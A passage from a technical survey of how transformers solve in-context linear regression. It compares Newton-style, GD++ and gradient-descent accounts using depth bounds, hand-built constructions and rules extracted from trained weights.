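The gap between the eigenvalue clusters may explain why the transformer gains more Newton iterations per layer on this data. No eigenvalues lie between 75 and 1,000, but Newton's method started from a multiple of S still takes seven or eight iterations to cross that range. A network trained on this one spectrum could learn to cross it faster. If so, the extra iterations per layer would disappear if the eigenvalues varied from prompt to prompt as the eigenvectors do.

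### Depth when the model cannot change its inputs

Bordelon and colleagues studied randomly rotated covariances. These also have the same eigenvalues in every prompt, but the eigenvalues follow a power law instead of forming two clusters. The layers of their simplified linear-attention model update only the labels and predictions and leave the inputs unchanged. With rotated covariances, unlike with a fixed covariance, extra layers reduce the error even when the prompt is infinitely long.

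The error falls as a power of the number of layers L, because L gradient steps can resolve eigenvalues only down to a size proportional to 1/L. Doubling the depth therefore halves the smallest eigenvalue the model can resolve. The remaining error comes from the directions with smaller eigenvalues. If the directions with eigenvalues below a small λ contribute an error proportional to λ^β, the total error falls as L^(−β).

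If a network instead lowered this eigenvalue by a constant factor at every layer, as the transformer of Fu and colleagues seems to do, its error would fall exponentially with depth. Training models of different depths on the same power-law data could therefore distinguish the two accounts without fitted readouts. Bordelon and colleagues trained softmax attention models and found that depth still helps, in line with their theory. But both accounts predict this, so distinguishing them requires the shape of the curve of error against depth.

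Their analysis also shows that training need not produce the tuned schedule of large and small steps. When they gave each layer its own weights, which makes such a schedule possible, and started all layers from zero, the step sizes stayed equal throughout training. An ordinary transformer might behave differently because random initial weights would break the symmetry between layers.

Zhang and colleagues proved that their single linear-attention layer fails on new covariances even after training on varied ones. Larger GPT-2-style models did better, especially when their training prompts had varied covariances, which suggests that depth or nonlinearity lets a network adapt to each prompt.

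### Rules that improve the conditioning as they go

The results on ill-conditioned problems are consistent with any method that makes the problem better conditioned from layer to layer. Two examples are Iterative Newton and GD++, which transforms the inputs as well as the labels.

Lutz, Haris and colleagues (2026), in *A Transformer-Derived Iterative Preconditioner*, found another rule in a trained softmax-attention model. Their task had 15 noiseless examples in 15 dimensions, with normally distributed inputs. With as many examples as dimensions, the condition number is usually large and varies greatly between prompts, so no single schedule of step sizes would suit them all. To make the learned computation easier to interpret, they applied random rotations to the examples and the input coordinates at every layer, then reversed the rotations.

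In the trained model, each layer adds to every example a weighted mixture of the examples in the prompt. It changes the labels in the same way, so y = Xw still holds with the same w. Lutz and colleagues tracked the matrix XXᵀ, which has the same nonzero eigenvalues as S. The median condition number of XXᵀ fell from about 3,000 to below 10 at the best layer, although the training loss measured only the final prediction.

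The model's error across layers matched neither gradient descent nor conjugate gradient. Lutz and colleagues turned the rule into a standalone algorithm and proved that, for an idealised version, the number of iterations needed to reach a fixed target condition number grows only logarithmically with the initial one. Newton's method has the same logarithmic dependence on κ, but this rule never estimates the inverse of S. We therefore can't tell which of these methods a transformer uses from its tolerance of ill-conditioned data.

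## What a stack of layers can compute: constructions and depth bounds

Theorists have also asked what a given number of layers could compute with the best possible weights. A construction is a set of hand-chosen weights that makes a transformer run a particular algorithm, which shows that the transformer has enough layers for that algorithm. A depth bound is a proof that a transformer with fewer than a certain number of layers can't solve the task, whatever its weights.

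### Newton's method in k + 8 layers

Fu and colleagues proved that a transformer with k + 8 layers can run k Newton iterations exactly. Newton's method works on a matrix M, but each position in a transformer holds only a vector, so their construction stores both xₜ and the product Mxₜ at the position of each input xₜ.

An iteration has to replace Mxₜ with (2M − MSM)xₜ. S is the sum of xⱼxⱼᵀ over the examples, and M is symmetric, so

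MSMxₜ = Σⱼ ((Mxⱼ)·xₜ) Mxⱼ.

This sum is an attention operation. The layer weights each stored vector Mxⱼ by its match with xₜ and adds the results. With the weights scaled by −½, the position then holds Mxₜ − ½MSMxₜ, and the feed-forward part doubles it. In the earlier one-dimensional case, with S = 4 and a guess of 0.1, attention gives 0.1 − 0.02 = 0.08 and doubling gives 0.16, the next Newton guess.

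The attention here uses ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, so a single head can pass on only positive matches. A second head handles the negative ones. The printed proof gives both heads the same value matrix, so their outputs add up to the absolute value of the match. Reversing the sign of the second head's value matrix fixes this error without changing the layer count, since ReLU(a) − ReLU(−a) = a.

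The other eight layers set up the iteration and compute the prediction. The first three copy each input, compute αSxₜ and subtract the leftover copy, which gives the starting matrix M₀ = αS. The labels stay in their own positions until the last five layers. These layers put each yⱼ and Mxⱼ in the same position, multiply them, sum the products to get w = MXᵀy, copy w to the position of the new input and take its inner product with that input.

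### How far the constructions are from the trained network

An earlier construction, in *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (Giannou, Rajput and colleagues, 2023), used a general template for running programs and needed 13 layers per Newton iteration. Giannou and colleagues later reduced this to two linear attention layers for any square matrix and one for a symmetric matrix such as S. Their later construction stores M itself, with one column at each of d positions, and makes room for it by placing an identity matrix beside the examples in the prompt. The full regression takes k + 3 layers for k iterations, each layer with two heads and a width of 4d + 3, which is 83 when d = 20. The three extra layers form S, apply the final M to the new input, and bring in the labels.

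| Construction | Layers for k iterations | Iterations that fit in 12 layers | Layers for 21 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* | at least 13k | 0 | at least 273 |
| Fu and colleagues | k + 8 | 4 | 29 |
| Giannou and colleagues | k + 3 | 9 | 24 |

The trained 12-layer network matched 21 iterations, far more than any of these constructions could run at that depth. With 40 evenly spread examples, where κ is about 34, four iterations from a multiple of S leave more than 98 per cent of the weight on the flattest axis missing, and nine leave 64 per cent missing. Nine iterations from a multiple of the identity, by contrast, would bring the error below one part in a million. So 12 layers are enough for an accurate Newton solver, but not for the one in Fu and colleagues' proof.

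The construction also differs from the trained network in its attention. The layers that run the Newton iterations use ReLU attention divided by the number of examples, whereas the trained network uses softmax. Softmax weights are positive and sum to one, so softmax attention can only approximate the signed sums in the proof. Some of the hand-chosen weights also depend on the number of examples, although Fu and colleagues note that extra counting operations could avoid this.

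A bigger gap between the proof and the trained network is the causal mask, which lets each position attend only to earlier ones. The trained network has this mask and solves a separate regression problem at every position, while the proof lets every position attend to the whole prompt. With a causal mask, position j would store Mⱼxⱼ, where Mⱼ comes from the first j examples only, but the update at a later position t needs Mₜxⱼ. Fu and colleagues sketch an extension for prompts with many more examples than dimensions, where Mⱼ and Mₜ nearly agree. They leave the formal analysis open and warn that errors from the early positions may propagate. Multi-layer constructions of gradient descent have the same problem, because with a causal mask they correct each example's label using only the prompt up to that example.

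The proof also fixes α in the weights, while in the experiments Fu and colleagues compute it from each prompt's S. A fixed α has to be small enough for the prompt whose S has the largest eigenvalue, so the iteration starts more slowly on other prompts. The number of layers needed then depends on the range of eigenvalues across all prompts as well as on the condition number of each one.

### How few layers could be enough

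Gatmiry and colleagues used this range to prove lower bounds on depth. Multiplying all the example inputs and labels in a prompt by √s multiplies S by s but doesn't change the weight vector w, so the correct prediction for a given new input stays the same. A network that works for all eigenvalues between 1 and κ must therefore return the same prediction for every s in that range.

With linear attention, the prediction is a polynomial in s. It equals zero at s = 0, because a prompt of zeros contains no information about w, so it must rise to the correct value by s = 1 and stay there until s = κ. Chebyshev polynomials solve this approximation problem best, and even they need a degree of order √κ. Gatmiry and colleagues show that a polynomial of degree below √κ/6 differs from the correct value by at least a quarter somewhere in the range.

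How fast the degree can grow depends on what each layer can update. If layers update only the labels and the running prediction, not the inputs, each layer raises the degree by one, so the network needs on the order of √κ layers. Chebyshev iteration attains this bound with one gradient step per layer, each with its own step size.

If a layer may also transform the inputs, the degree can grow much faster. Linear attention multiplies the query, key and value together, so it can triple the degree of everything stored in the network. After L layers, the degree of the prediction in s can reach (3ᴸ − 1)/2, which gives 1, 4, 13, 40 and 121 for the first five layers. The lower bound on depth drops to the order of log κ, which Newton's method attains.

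The next table applies these degree counts to a relative weight error of 10⁻³. The last two columns give the number of layers that two known methods need. The GD++ column uses the constants explained below and is for the case where each position already holds an input and its label.

| κ | Minimum if layers update only labels | Minimum for any linear attention | GD++ | Fu and colleagues' construction |
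|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 22 | 4 | 8 | 21 |
| 100 | 38 | 4 | 9 | 25 |
| 1,700 | 157 | 6 | 12 | 33 |

The third column is probably too optimistic because it is based only on the degree, and a few layers of attention can't produce every polynomial of degree 40.

Gatmiry and colleagues also point out that the Newton layers in Fu and colleagues' construction all have the same weights, so a looped transformer can also attain the log κ bound. Sharing weights takes more steps when layers update only the labels. Chebyshev iteration needs a different step size at each layer, so Gatmiry and colleagues' shared-weight construction uses plain gradient descent, which needs on the order of κ loops.

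The bounds depend on the network's inability to divide. In the hardest cases, S can be s times the identity. One gradient step of size 1/s solves such a problem exactly, but fixed weights have to work for every s. A network that could estimate s and divide by it would need very few layers for these prompts. The theorem covers linear and ReLU attention without feed-forward layers, but the GPT-2 architecture also has softmax and layer normalisation, which both divide. The bounds therefore don't strictly apply to the network that Fu and colleagues measured.

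The range also explains why Bordelon and colleagues found no benefit from extra layers on very long prompts with evenly spread inputs. For such prompts, S is always nearly the same multiple of the identity, so the range shrinks to a point and one step size suits them all.

### The test on trained models

Gatmiry and colleagues also trained linear attention models on prompts with 20 examples in ten dimensions. For each prompt, the input covariance was s times the identity, with s drawn uniformly between 1 and κ, where κ was 2, 4 or 8. Models trained with a larger κ needed more layers to reach a low error, as the theory predicts. A single layer repeated L times did almost as well as L separate layers.

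This is a weak test of the √κ bound. No prompt came from an ill-conditioned covariance, since s changes only the overall scale. Sampling 20 normally distributed inputs in ten dimensions spreads the eigenvalues of S by a factor of about 34, so their full range grows from a factor of roughly 70 at κ = 2 to 270 at κ = 8. Three values of κ spanning a fourfold increase can show that the required depth grows, but can hardly distinguish a square root from a logarithm or a straight line. All the models also updated only the labels, so the experiment didn't test the log κ bound.

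Giannou and colleagues trained linear attention models without that restriction, on ten-dimensional inputs with 50 examples. On typical inputs, the predictions of models with one to six layers fell between those of ordinary Newton iterations and those of the third-order version, which cubes the error at each step. They explain this by comparing the highest power of a symmetric matrix that each method can reach. Two attention layers can reach the ninth power, while two ordinary Newton iterations reach the seventh and two third-order iterations the seventeenth. This makes it plausible that a layer could do somewhat more than one Newton iteration, but it doesn't show that the models ran anything like Newton's method.

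### GD++ layer by layer

A layer that looks like a gradient step can benefit from changing the inputs, as in GD++. Von Oswald and colleagues write that GD++ performs an "iterative curvature correction".

A linear attention layer takes a gradient step when it adds up the labels in proportion to the matches xⱼ·xᵢ. If it adds up the inputs instead, the result is Σⱼ (xⱼ·xᵢ)xⱼ = Sxᵢ. GD++ does both in the same layer:

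xᵢ ← xᵢ − γSxᵢ

yᵢ ← yᵢ − β(Σⱼ yⱼxⱼ)·xᵢ

Here yᵢ is the part of the label that the layers so far have not fitted, and both updates use the values from before the layer. The new input goes through the same two updates. Its label slot starts at zero and accumulates the negative of the prediction.

The first update replaces S with (I − γS)S(I − γS), so an eigenvalue λ becomes λ(1 − γλ)². Large eigenvalues shrink more than small ones, which makes the problem better conditioned. The second update multiplies the missing fraction on each axis by 1 − βλ, where λ is that axis's current eigenvalue. With γ = 0, the inputs never change and the rule reduces to plain gradient descent.

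Let λmax be the largest eigenvalue at the current layer, and choose γ = 1/(3λmax) and β = 1/λmax. The value 1/3 is the largest input constant that never changes the order of the eigenvalues. Writing r for an eigenvalue divided by λmax, each layer has two effects:

missing fraction ← missing fraction × (1 − r)

r ← r(3 − r)²/4

The steepest axis has r = 1, so the first layer removes all the error along it. The table shows the flattest axis of a problem with κ = 100, where r starts at 0.01. The last column gives the fraction still missing after the same number of Newton iterations, started from a multiple of the identity.

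| Layer | Condition number before the layer | Missing fraction after the layer, GD++ | Missing fraction, Newton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.990 | 0.980 |
| 2 | 44.7 | 0.968 | 0.961 |
| 3 | 20.2 | 0.920 | 0.923 |
| 4 | 9.3 | 0.821 | 0.851 |
| 5 | 4.4 | 0.636 | 0.725 |
| 6 | 2.3 | 0.360 | 0.526 |
| 7 | 1.4 | 0.103 | 0.276 |
| 8 | 1.07 | 0.0069 | 0.076 |
| 9 | 1.003 | 0.00002 | 0.006 |

Plain gradient descent with the same label constant would need about 1,060 steps to get as far as these nine layers. It would need 533 with the best fixed step size, and Chebyshev iteration would need 57.

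The two phases of Newton's method appear here as well. While r is small, (3 − r)²/4 is close to 9/4, so each layer divides the condition number by about 2.25. Once r is close to 1, each layer roughly squares the distance from perfect conditioning, taking δ = 1 − r to about ¾δ².

Vladymyrov and colleagues used these two phases to prove that GD++ needs only on the order of log κ + log log(1/ε) layers. In their proof, every layer except the last transforms only the inputs, and the last takes one gradient step on the data, which are by then almost perfectly conditioned. In the example above, this schedule would leave 0.3 per cent of the weight missing after nine layers, and no prediction could be read out before the ninth. Updating the labels at every layer gives a smaller error and makes the predictions improve from layer to layer, as they do in Fu and colleagues' measurements.

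The example assumes that each layer's constants fit the prompt exactly, but a network with fixed weights has to use an estimate of λmax. GD++ still works fairly well when the estimate is bad. If the true maximum is 10 per cent above the estimate, the first layer leaves an error of −0.1 on that axis instead of zero, and the second reduces it to less than 0.001. The Chebyshev schedule from earlier would multiply the error on such an axis by about 30 over 12 steps. If the estimate is too high, GD++ needs a little more depth, because every r starts lower.

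Under Fu and colleagues' procedure, a network running GD++ would look much like one running Newton's method, and the number of matching gradient steps would grow exponentially with depth. Each added layer divides the smallest eigenvalue the network can handle by 2.25, equivalent to 2.3 Newton iterations if Newton starts from a multiple of S. At that rate, GD++ would need about nine layers to match 21 Newton iterations, leaving layers free in a 12-layer network to combine the inputs with their labels first. The one-head transformer's slope of 2.2 iterations per layer is close to the GD++ value, but this may be a coincidence, since a different input constant would give a different slope.

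### Two names for the same rate

A fast convergence rate therefore can't settle whether a transformer uses gradient descent or Newton's method, because a rule described as preconditioned gradient descent can converge like Newton. The algebra shows how closely the two descriptions overlap. Gradient descent, GD++ and iterative Newton all have the form

wₖ₊₁ = wₖ − Pₖ(Swₖ − Xᵀy),

where the bracket is the gradient and Pₖ is a matrix that rescales it. For plain gradient descent, Pₖ is a constant multiple of the identity. For iterative Newton, Pₖ is Mₖ. This follows from wₖ = MₖXᵀy, because

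wₖ₊₁ = (2Mₖ − MₖSMₖ)Xᵀy = wₖ − Mₖ(Swₖ − Xᵀy).

For GD++, Pₖ is β times the square of the matrix that the previous layers have applied to the inputs. In both GD++ and iterative Newton, Pₖ approaches the inverse of S as the method converges. Iterative Newton is thus a form of preconditioned gradient descent that recomputes its preconditioner at every step.

Fu and colleagues argue that preconditioned gradient descent converges only linearly. This is true for a fixed preconditioner, but GD++ changes its preconditioner at every layer. Fu and colleagues count the theorem on GD++ as support for their position, because GD++ implicitly approximates the inverse of S and they consider any method that uses curvature this way second-order, regardless of its name.

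Vladymyrov, von Oswald and colleagues take the same theorem as a plausible explanation of Fu and colleagues' measurements. They describe linear transformers as running a variant of preconditioned gradient descent, and show that it can be fast enough to resemble Newton's method. On this reading, the basic operation of a layer is gradient descent, as the gradient-descent account held, but the conditioning also improves with each layer.

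Lutz and colleagues recovered such a rule from trained weights. They identify its single-output case with GD++, which von Oswald and colleagues had interpreted as preconditioned gradient descent, and compare its effect on the inputs to the Newton–Schulz method. A singular value of X is the square root of an eigenvalue of S. When the input constant is 1/3, each layer changes this singular value, after rescaling, from σ to σ(3 − σ²)/2. This is exactly the Newton–Schulz iteration for making the columns of a matrix orthonormal, which is closely related to the one for inverting S.

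Fu and colleagues have the stronger argument about the term "second-order", because the usual lower bounds for first-order methods are stated in gradient evaluations, and a GD++ layer can achieve by matrix multiplication what would otherwise take many evaluations. But this argument gives no reason to prefer iterative Newton to GD++ as a description of the network. The two differ in what the layers store. Fu and colleagues' Newton construction keeps the original inputs and refines Mxₜ beside them, whereas GD++ replaces the inputs with better-conditioned ones. Examining the hidden states or the weights could reveal this difference even if the error curves looked the same.

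### What training has to add

None of the constructions shows that training would produce it. The same stack of linear attention layers can run plain gradient descent, Chebyshev iteration or GD++, depending on a few constants per layer, so proving that it can run one of them is not evidence against the others. Fu and colleagues conclude from their construction that transformers converge at the same rate as iterative Newton, but it shows only that some transformer does. The survey *Looped Transformers* similarly notes that the condition number in the depth bound of a gradient descent construction describes the convergence of the forward computation, not the optimisation of the model's parameters.

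There are proofs about training for simpler models. In an earlier paper, *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-context Learning?* (2024), Gatmiry and the same four colleagues proved that a looped linear transformer with the lowest possible training loss runs several steps of preconditioned gradient descent, with a preconditioner close to the inverse of the inputs' covariance. They also proved that gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps, converges for this model. The preconditioner depends on the distribution of the inputs and stays the same for every prompt, so the result doesn't explain how a network could learn to adapt to a new covariance.

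Two experiments on ten-dimensional regression show how much a model's accuracy can depend on training. Vladymyrov and colleagues fixed the form of each layer to GD++ and trained only its constants, on prompts with 20 noiseless examples. The loss was 1.8 with one layer, 0.34 with two, 0.019 with three, 0.0001 with four and about 3 × 10⁻¹² with seven. According to the random-matrix formula used earlier, going from one gradient step to seven could reduce the error only about 85-fold, so these models clearly benefited from transforming the inputs. Linear attention with unrestricted weight matrices reached almost the same loss at seven layers.

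Giannou and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant improvement beyond four layers in their linear attention models. They attribute this to the training process and note that nobody has identified the best way to train linear transformers deeper than five or six layers. Vladymyrov and colleagues had to adjust the learning rate for some of their deeper models and report the best of five runs. The two experiments used different prompts and numbers of heads, but both architectures could have run a solver that kept improving with depth.

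## Algorithms read out of trained weights

In a small enough trained model, researchers can read each layer's constants from the weights, write down the rule the layer applies, and run that rule alongside the model.

Extracting the update rule from the trained weights fixes the mapping from layers to iterations, because each layer is then one iteration by definition. The similarity-based procedure instead searches for the iteration count that best matches a layer, and it always finds one. With an extracted rule, there is no step count to choose and no readout to fit, so a wrong rule produces a visible mismatch.

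### Two constants per layer

Lutz and colleagues trained linear attention models to complete matrices. Each matrix has four blocks, with A and C on top and B and D below. The prompt contains A, B and C, with zeros in place of D, and the model has to fill in D. The whole matrix has the same rank as A, so D = BA⁺C, where A⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of A.

Regression is the special case in which D is a single number, the missing label of a new input B. The rows of A are the example inputs, and C holds their labels. The formula BA⁺C gives the OLS prediction.

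In the main experiment, A was an 18-by-18 matrix of rank 10 and D was 2 by 2. The matrices had a condition number on the order of 1,000. Lutz and colleagues define this as a ratio of singular values, so κ for S would be its square, around a million.

Lutz and colleagues simplified the trained weights in stages. Pruning each layer from eight attention heads to one had little effect on test error. The remaining head depends on two 20-by-20 matrices, one that determines how strongly two rows match and one that determines what a row passes to the others. They set the small entries of these matrices to zero and rounded the rest to a few shared values, checking that performance did not suffer.

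Three numbers per layer remained in place of 800. One scales the match between two rows, which depends only on their inputs. The other two scale the inputs and the labels that a row passes on. Multiplying these out gives a two-line rule:

A ← A − ηρAAᵀA

C ← C − γρAAᵀC

Here ρ is 1/‖A‖², where ‖A‖ is the largest singular value of A. The same two lines update B and D, with BAᵀ in place of AAᵀ. Lutz and colleagues call the rule EAGLE, for Emergent Algorithm for Global Low-rank Estimation. When there is a single output, EAGLE is the same as GD++.

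They then compared the rule with the trained model after every layer, on every entry of the matrix and not only the prediction. The table gives the mean squared difference per entry in units of 10⁻⁴, averaged over ten training runs.

| Model | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | After layer 3 | After layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 2.36 | 5.27 | 3.70 | 2.16 |
| Distributed | 0.62 | 1.40 | 1.28 | 1.32 |
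| Compute-limited | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

The last two rows come from models that Lutz and colleagues trained separately under restrictions. In the distributed version, each head receives only one machine's share of the data. In the compute-limited version, attention uses a five-dimensional projection of the inputs. Both learned the same rule, apart from an averaging step in the first and a random projection in the second.

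The largest squared difference is 5.27 × 10⁻⁴. Its square root, 0.023, is roughly 5 to 7 per cent of the typical size of an entry in the prompt. The inputs shrink from layer to layer, so the relative difference may be larger in the later layers. The rule matches the model closely but leaves out some of what the model does.

Even so, this is a much stricter test than comparing predictions. Fu and colleagues' Newton construction would fail it even if its predictions were perfect, because it leaves the inputs unchanged. In this model, the weights show that the layers transform the inputs, as GD++ does.

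### Which constants the theorem covers

Each layer changes a singular value σ of A to σ(1 − ηρσ²), which evens out the singular values as in the earlier GD++ example. Lutz and colleagues prove second-order convergence for η = 1/3 and γ = 1. Their appendix instead uses η = 1, γ = 3 and ρ = 1/(3‖A‖²), which gives the same rule. Implementations have to use one version consistently, because combining η = 1 with ρ = 1/‖A‖² makes the first step multiply the largest singular value by zero. This removes the corresponding direction from the inputs, so later layers can't correct any error that remains there.

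The trained weights have η ≈ 1 and γ ≈ 1.9. Fixed weights can't measure ‖A‖ for each prompt, so these values are relative to the largest ‖A‖ typically found in a training batch of 1,024 prompts. A prompt whose ‖A‖² is a third of the maximum gets an effective η of 1/3, the value in the theorem. A prompt at the maximum would lose its top direction, and the error there would be 1 − 1.9 = −0.9 times the original. The loss occasionally spiked during training, which Lutz and colleagues attribute to prompts with an unusually large ‖A‖.

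The theorem therefore covers an idealised rule that rescales itself for each prompt. Lutz and colleagues also found that multiplying both of this rule's constants by anything from 0.2 to 2 made little difference, but going from η = 1/3 to η = 1 triples η, which is outside that range.

The proof tracks the two phases of GD++ described earlier, so the number of layers needed is again of order log κ + log log(1/ε). The proof's explicit layer count is too low because one step of the proof omits a factor of 1/3 from an exponent. For an initial κ of 10,000, the proof puts κ below 2 by the eighth iteration, when it is still about 16. Correcting the error changes the constant in the layer count but not the order.

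The trained model has too few layers to demonstrate second-order convergence. With the theorem's constants, a problem with κ around a million would take about 20 layers, and the comparison above covers only four. The model can still predict well because directions with small singular values contribute little to D. Its squared error is about 0.001, no more than about 1 per cent of the mean square of the entries. The evidence for second-order convergence comes from the theorem and from separate tests of the extracted rule.

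Lutz and colleagues tested EAGLE on 240 by 240 matrices against gradient descent, conjugate gradient and a direct least-squares solver. When the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value was 10,000, EAGLE needed about 100 times fewer iterations than conjugate gradient. But each EAGLE iteration multiplies whole matrices, which at this size takes roughly 240 times as much arithmetic as a conjugate gradient step. The saving is in sequential steps, which a transformer's fixed number of layers limits.

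In the distributed version, each machine can condition only its own share of the data, and the machines then average their updates to the labels and predictions. Lutz and colleagues prove that the number of iterations is then of order log κ + (1/α) log(1/ε), where α is at most 1 and falls as the machines' data overlap more. Unless α is 1, the guaranteed convergence is only linear, even though every machine applies the same update as before. A layer-by-layer error curve from such a model could therefore look first-order.

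### Gradient descent or matrix inversion

Lutz and colleagues object to describing the rule as preconditioned gradient descent, and their better argument is about the order of operations. In Vladymyrov and colleagues' convergence proof, GD++ conditions the inputs first and takes a single gradient step at the end. The trained layers condition the inputs and take gradient steps throughout, with γ about 1.9 times η.

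They also argue that gradient descent searches for a weight vector, whereas nothing in the training tells the model that such a vector exists. This argument is weaker, because their own appendix rewrites the rule as an update of weights. If we read the matrix the other way round, with the examples in the columns of A and their labels in B, the update is

W ← W − γρ(WA − B)Aᵀ.

The predictions are the same as before at every step. The expression (WA − B)Aᵀ is the gradient of the squared error on the current, partly conditioned data, so each layer takes a gradient step. The layers also apply a version of the Newton–Schulz iteration to the inputs. Since the weights show what the layers compute, whether to call the algorithm gradient descent or Newton's method is only a choice of name.

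### Other tasks, other rules

The update rule a transformer learns depends on the training task. Vladymyrov and colleagues trained linear transformers on regression problems whose noise level varied from prompt to prompt. The learned weight matrices were again nearly diagonal. A diagonal model has four parameters per layer, and GD++ uses two of them, one to update the inputs and one to update the labels.

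The other two help the model adapt to noise. The first shrinks the labels by an amount that depends on their total size, which approximates the shrinkage in ridge regression. The second lets the inputs change in proportion to the labels. In a simplified two-layer case, this makes the effective step smaller when the noise is higher. A GD++ model, which lacks both, behaved as if every prompt had the same noise level.

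Vladymyrov and colleagues tested the simplification by training separate models with diagonal weights. When the noise level was uniformly distributed, these models did about as well as models with full matrices. The researchers still believe the two kinds of model are not identical. Equal performance can't show whether they are, so running an extracted rule beside the original model is more informative.

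Algorithms are harder to extract from softmax attention than from linear attention. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* analyses trained softmax attention, but only with one layer, so there is no sequence of iterations to recover. In the 2026 study where the condition number fell from about 3,000 to below 10, Lutz and colleagues extracted a rule from a softmax model with 30 layers, one head per layer and no feed-forward parts.

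Lutz and colleagues replaced the weights in each of the model's 30 layers with two numbers. The first, γ, multiplies the match scores between examples before the softmax, and the second, α, multiplies the mixture of examples that the layer adds. The new predictions agreed with the original ones with an R² above 0.98, and the mean squared error changed by 0.0064, or 0.6 per cent of the label variance.

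In 80 per cent of the layers, α is smaller than 1 in size and has the opposite sign to γ. These layers make the examples less alike, either by adding to each example the ones it matches least or by subtracting the ones it matches most. In the median such layer, the condition number fell on 95.5 per cent of test prompts. The condition number sometimes rose in other layers, particularly near the end of the network, which is unsurprising when training optimizes only the final prediction.

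Lutz and colleagues also found that the errors of independently trained 30-layer models correlated at about 0.8 with each other, but at less than 0.5 with the errors of gradient descent or conjugate gradient. They did not compare the models' errors with those of Newton's method or GD++.

This result is restricted to a model that Lutz and colleagues trained with random rotations at every layer. The rotations mix the examples again at each layer, and the extracted rule relies on that mixing. An ordinary transformer has no such operation, so it may have to condition its inputs in another way.

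### What carries over to GPT-2-style models

None of these extractions covers the network that Fu and colleagues measured, which has 12 layers with softmax attention, feed-forward parts, layer normalisation and a causal mask, and receives inputs and labels at separate positions. In the linear models, each row contains both an input and its label, the prediction has a fixed place, and the loss applies only to the hidden block. The learned constants and the amount of work per layer in the linear models may therefore not carry over to Fu and colleagues' network.

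The extractions show that training on the final prediction alone can produce layers that progressively improve the conditioning of the data. To test whether the larger network does this, researchers could decode the example inputs from its hidden states and track their condition number across layers. The number should fall if the network runs something like GD++, and stay the same if it keeps the original inputs, as Fu and colleagues' construction does.

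A transformer can also run the steps of a learned algorithm across generated tokens instead of layers. *Transformers with CoT Discover Heavy-Ball Acceleration Through Training* (2026) studies a single layer of linear attention that generates intermediate steps as tokens before giving its final estimate of the weight vector. The heavy-ball method in the title is gradient descent with momentum. Matching layers to iterations would not reveal it, because the same layer carries out every step.

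### Dividing instead of iterating

A very small transformer may not iterate at all. Hagiwara (2026), in *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task*, studied straight-line fits with one input variable. Least squares then has a simple formula. The prediction at a new input u is

ȳ + (C/V)(u − x̄),

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages of the inputs and labels, V is the variance of the inputs, and C is now the covariance between inputs and labels. The only difficult operation for attention is the division by V, since attention without softmax only multiplies and adds.

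Layer normalisation can do the division, because it subtracts the average of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. Suppose a layer produces the vector (V, c, −c, −V), where c is a very small multiple of C(u − x̄). The average is zero and the standard deviation is almost exactly V/√2, so the second entry becomes about √2·c/V. If V = 2 and c = 0.006, then c/V is 0.003 and the second entry becomes about 0.0042. The output weights can then undo the scaling.

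Hagiwara built a two-layer transformer by hand on this principle. The first layer computes the averages and subtracts them, and the second computes V and C and divides. Neither layer refines an earlier estimate, so the layers can't be counted as iterations.

To see whether training finds this solution, Hagiwara trained ten models with two layers, two heads and a width of four. Each prompt had 50 noisy examples. The training target was the least-squares prediction instead of a label, and a penalty pushed unneeded input and output weights towards zero. If a model divides as the construction does, the reciprocal of the standard deviation in its second layer normalisation should rise and fall with 1/V across prompts.

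The correlation between the two was above 0.9 in only two of the ten runs. In one of them, Hagiwara found that the most heavily weighted output cell had a correlation of −0.994 with the least-squares prediction (the output weight can reverse the sign). But the run with the lowest test error had a correlation of only 0.51, and Hagiwara concludes that such a model may be able to find the answer in other ways.

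The hand-built solution in that study is approximate because the model includes the new input when it averages the examples. A follow-up from November 2026, *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer*, masks the new input to avoid this. Two of ten runs again had a correlation above 0.9, this time including the most accurate run, at 0.97. That run's output fits the terms of the least-squares formula with an R² of 0.99997, which shows only that the model reaches the right answer. The evidence that it divides is the 0.97 correlation, and neither study intervened on the layer normalisation to test whether the output depends on it in this way.

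Hagiwara suggests that the models may learn the closed-form solution because they are too small to run enough gradient steps, and leaves larger models to future work. Both studies also drew their test inputs from the training distribution.

A bigger limitation for this question is the single input variable. Once the averages are subtracted, S is a single number with condition number 1, so one division inverts it. A single division can't invert S in 20 dimensions. The Sherman–Morrison formula, which Akyürek and colleagues used in their construction for ridge regression, updates an existing inverse with one division per example. At one example per layer, a prompt with 40 examples would need 40 layers.

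A larger network could still combine division with iteration, for example by using layer normalisation to adjust its steps to the scale of each prompt. The linear models of Lutz and colleagues had to use one scale for a whole batch and sometimes failed on the largest prompts.

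## Tests outside the original setting: precision, shifted data and other regressions

A network that executed Newton's method exactly would behave predictably on prompts unlike those used to measure its layers. Extra layers would keep reducing the error until rounding stopped them, at a squared error of about 10⁻¹⁴ in 32-bit arithmetic. The network would handle any mixture of eigenvalues within its range, including mixtures absent from training. Multiplying every label by ten would multiply every prediction by ten, because the weight vector p(S)Xᵀy scales with the labels. Networks trained on related problems that also require inverting a matrix might behave the same way, although they could learn a different method.

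A network can fail such a test and still converge at a Newton-like rate on its training distribution. So for each failure, we need to determine whether it is evidence against the Newton-like rate or only against the claim that the network executes Newton's method exactly.

### Accuracy at greater depth

In *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025) tested whether accuracy keeps improving with depth. They trained softmax transformers with up to 64 layers on noiseless problems with 20 examples in five dimensions. They trained a separate model for each depth, so comparing depths doesn't require refitted readouts.

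At small depths, adding layers reduced the error faster than adding gradient descent steps did, which agrees with the measurements of Fu and colleagues. The gains shrank at greater depths, and models with 32 and 64 layers had nearly the same error. The deepest models reached a squared error of around 10⁻⁸, while gradient descent eventually reached an error almost a million times lower.

The deepest models had enough layers to get below this error floor. In a later test, Liu and colleagues fixed the condition number of S at 25. At that value, Newton's method started from a multiple of S reaches a weight error of 10⁻⁷ in 14 iterations, and Chebyshev iteration reaches it in 42. A 64-layer network could run either method to the limit of the arithmetic. The floor is therefore evidence against the models executing either method exactly, and it doesn't favor one method over the other.

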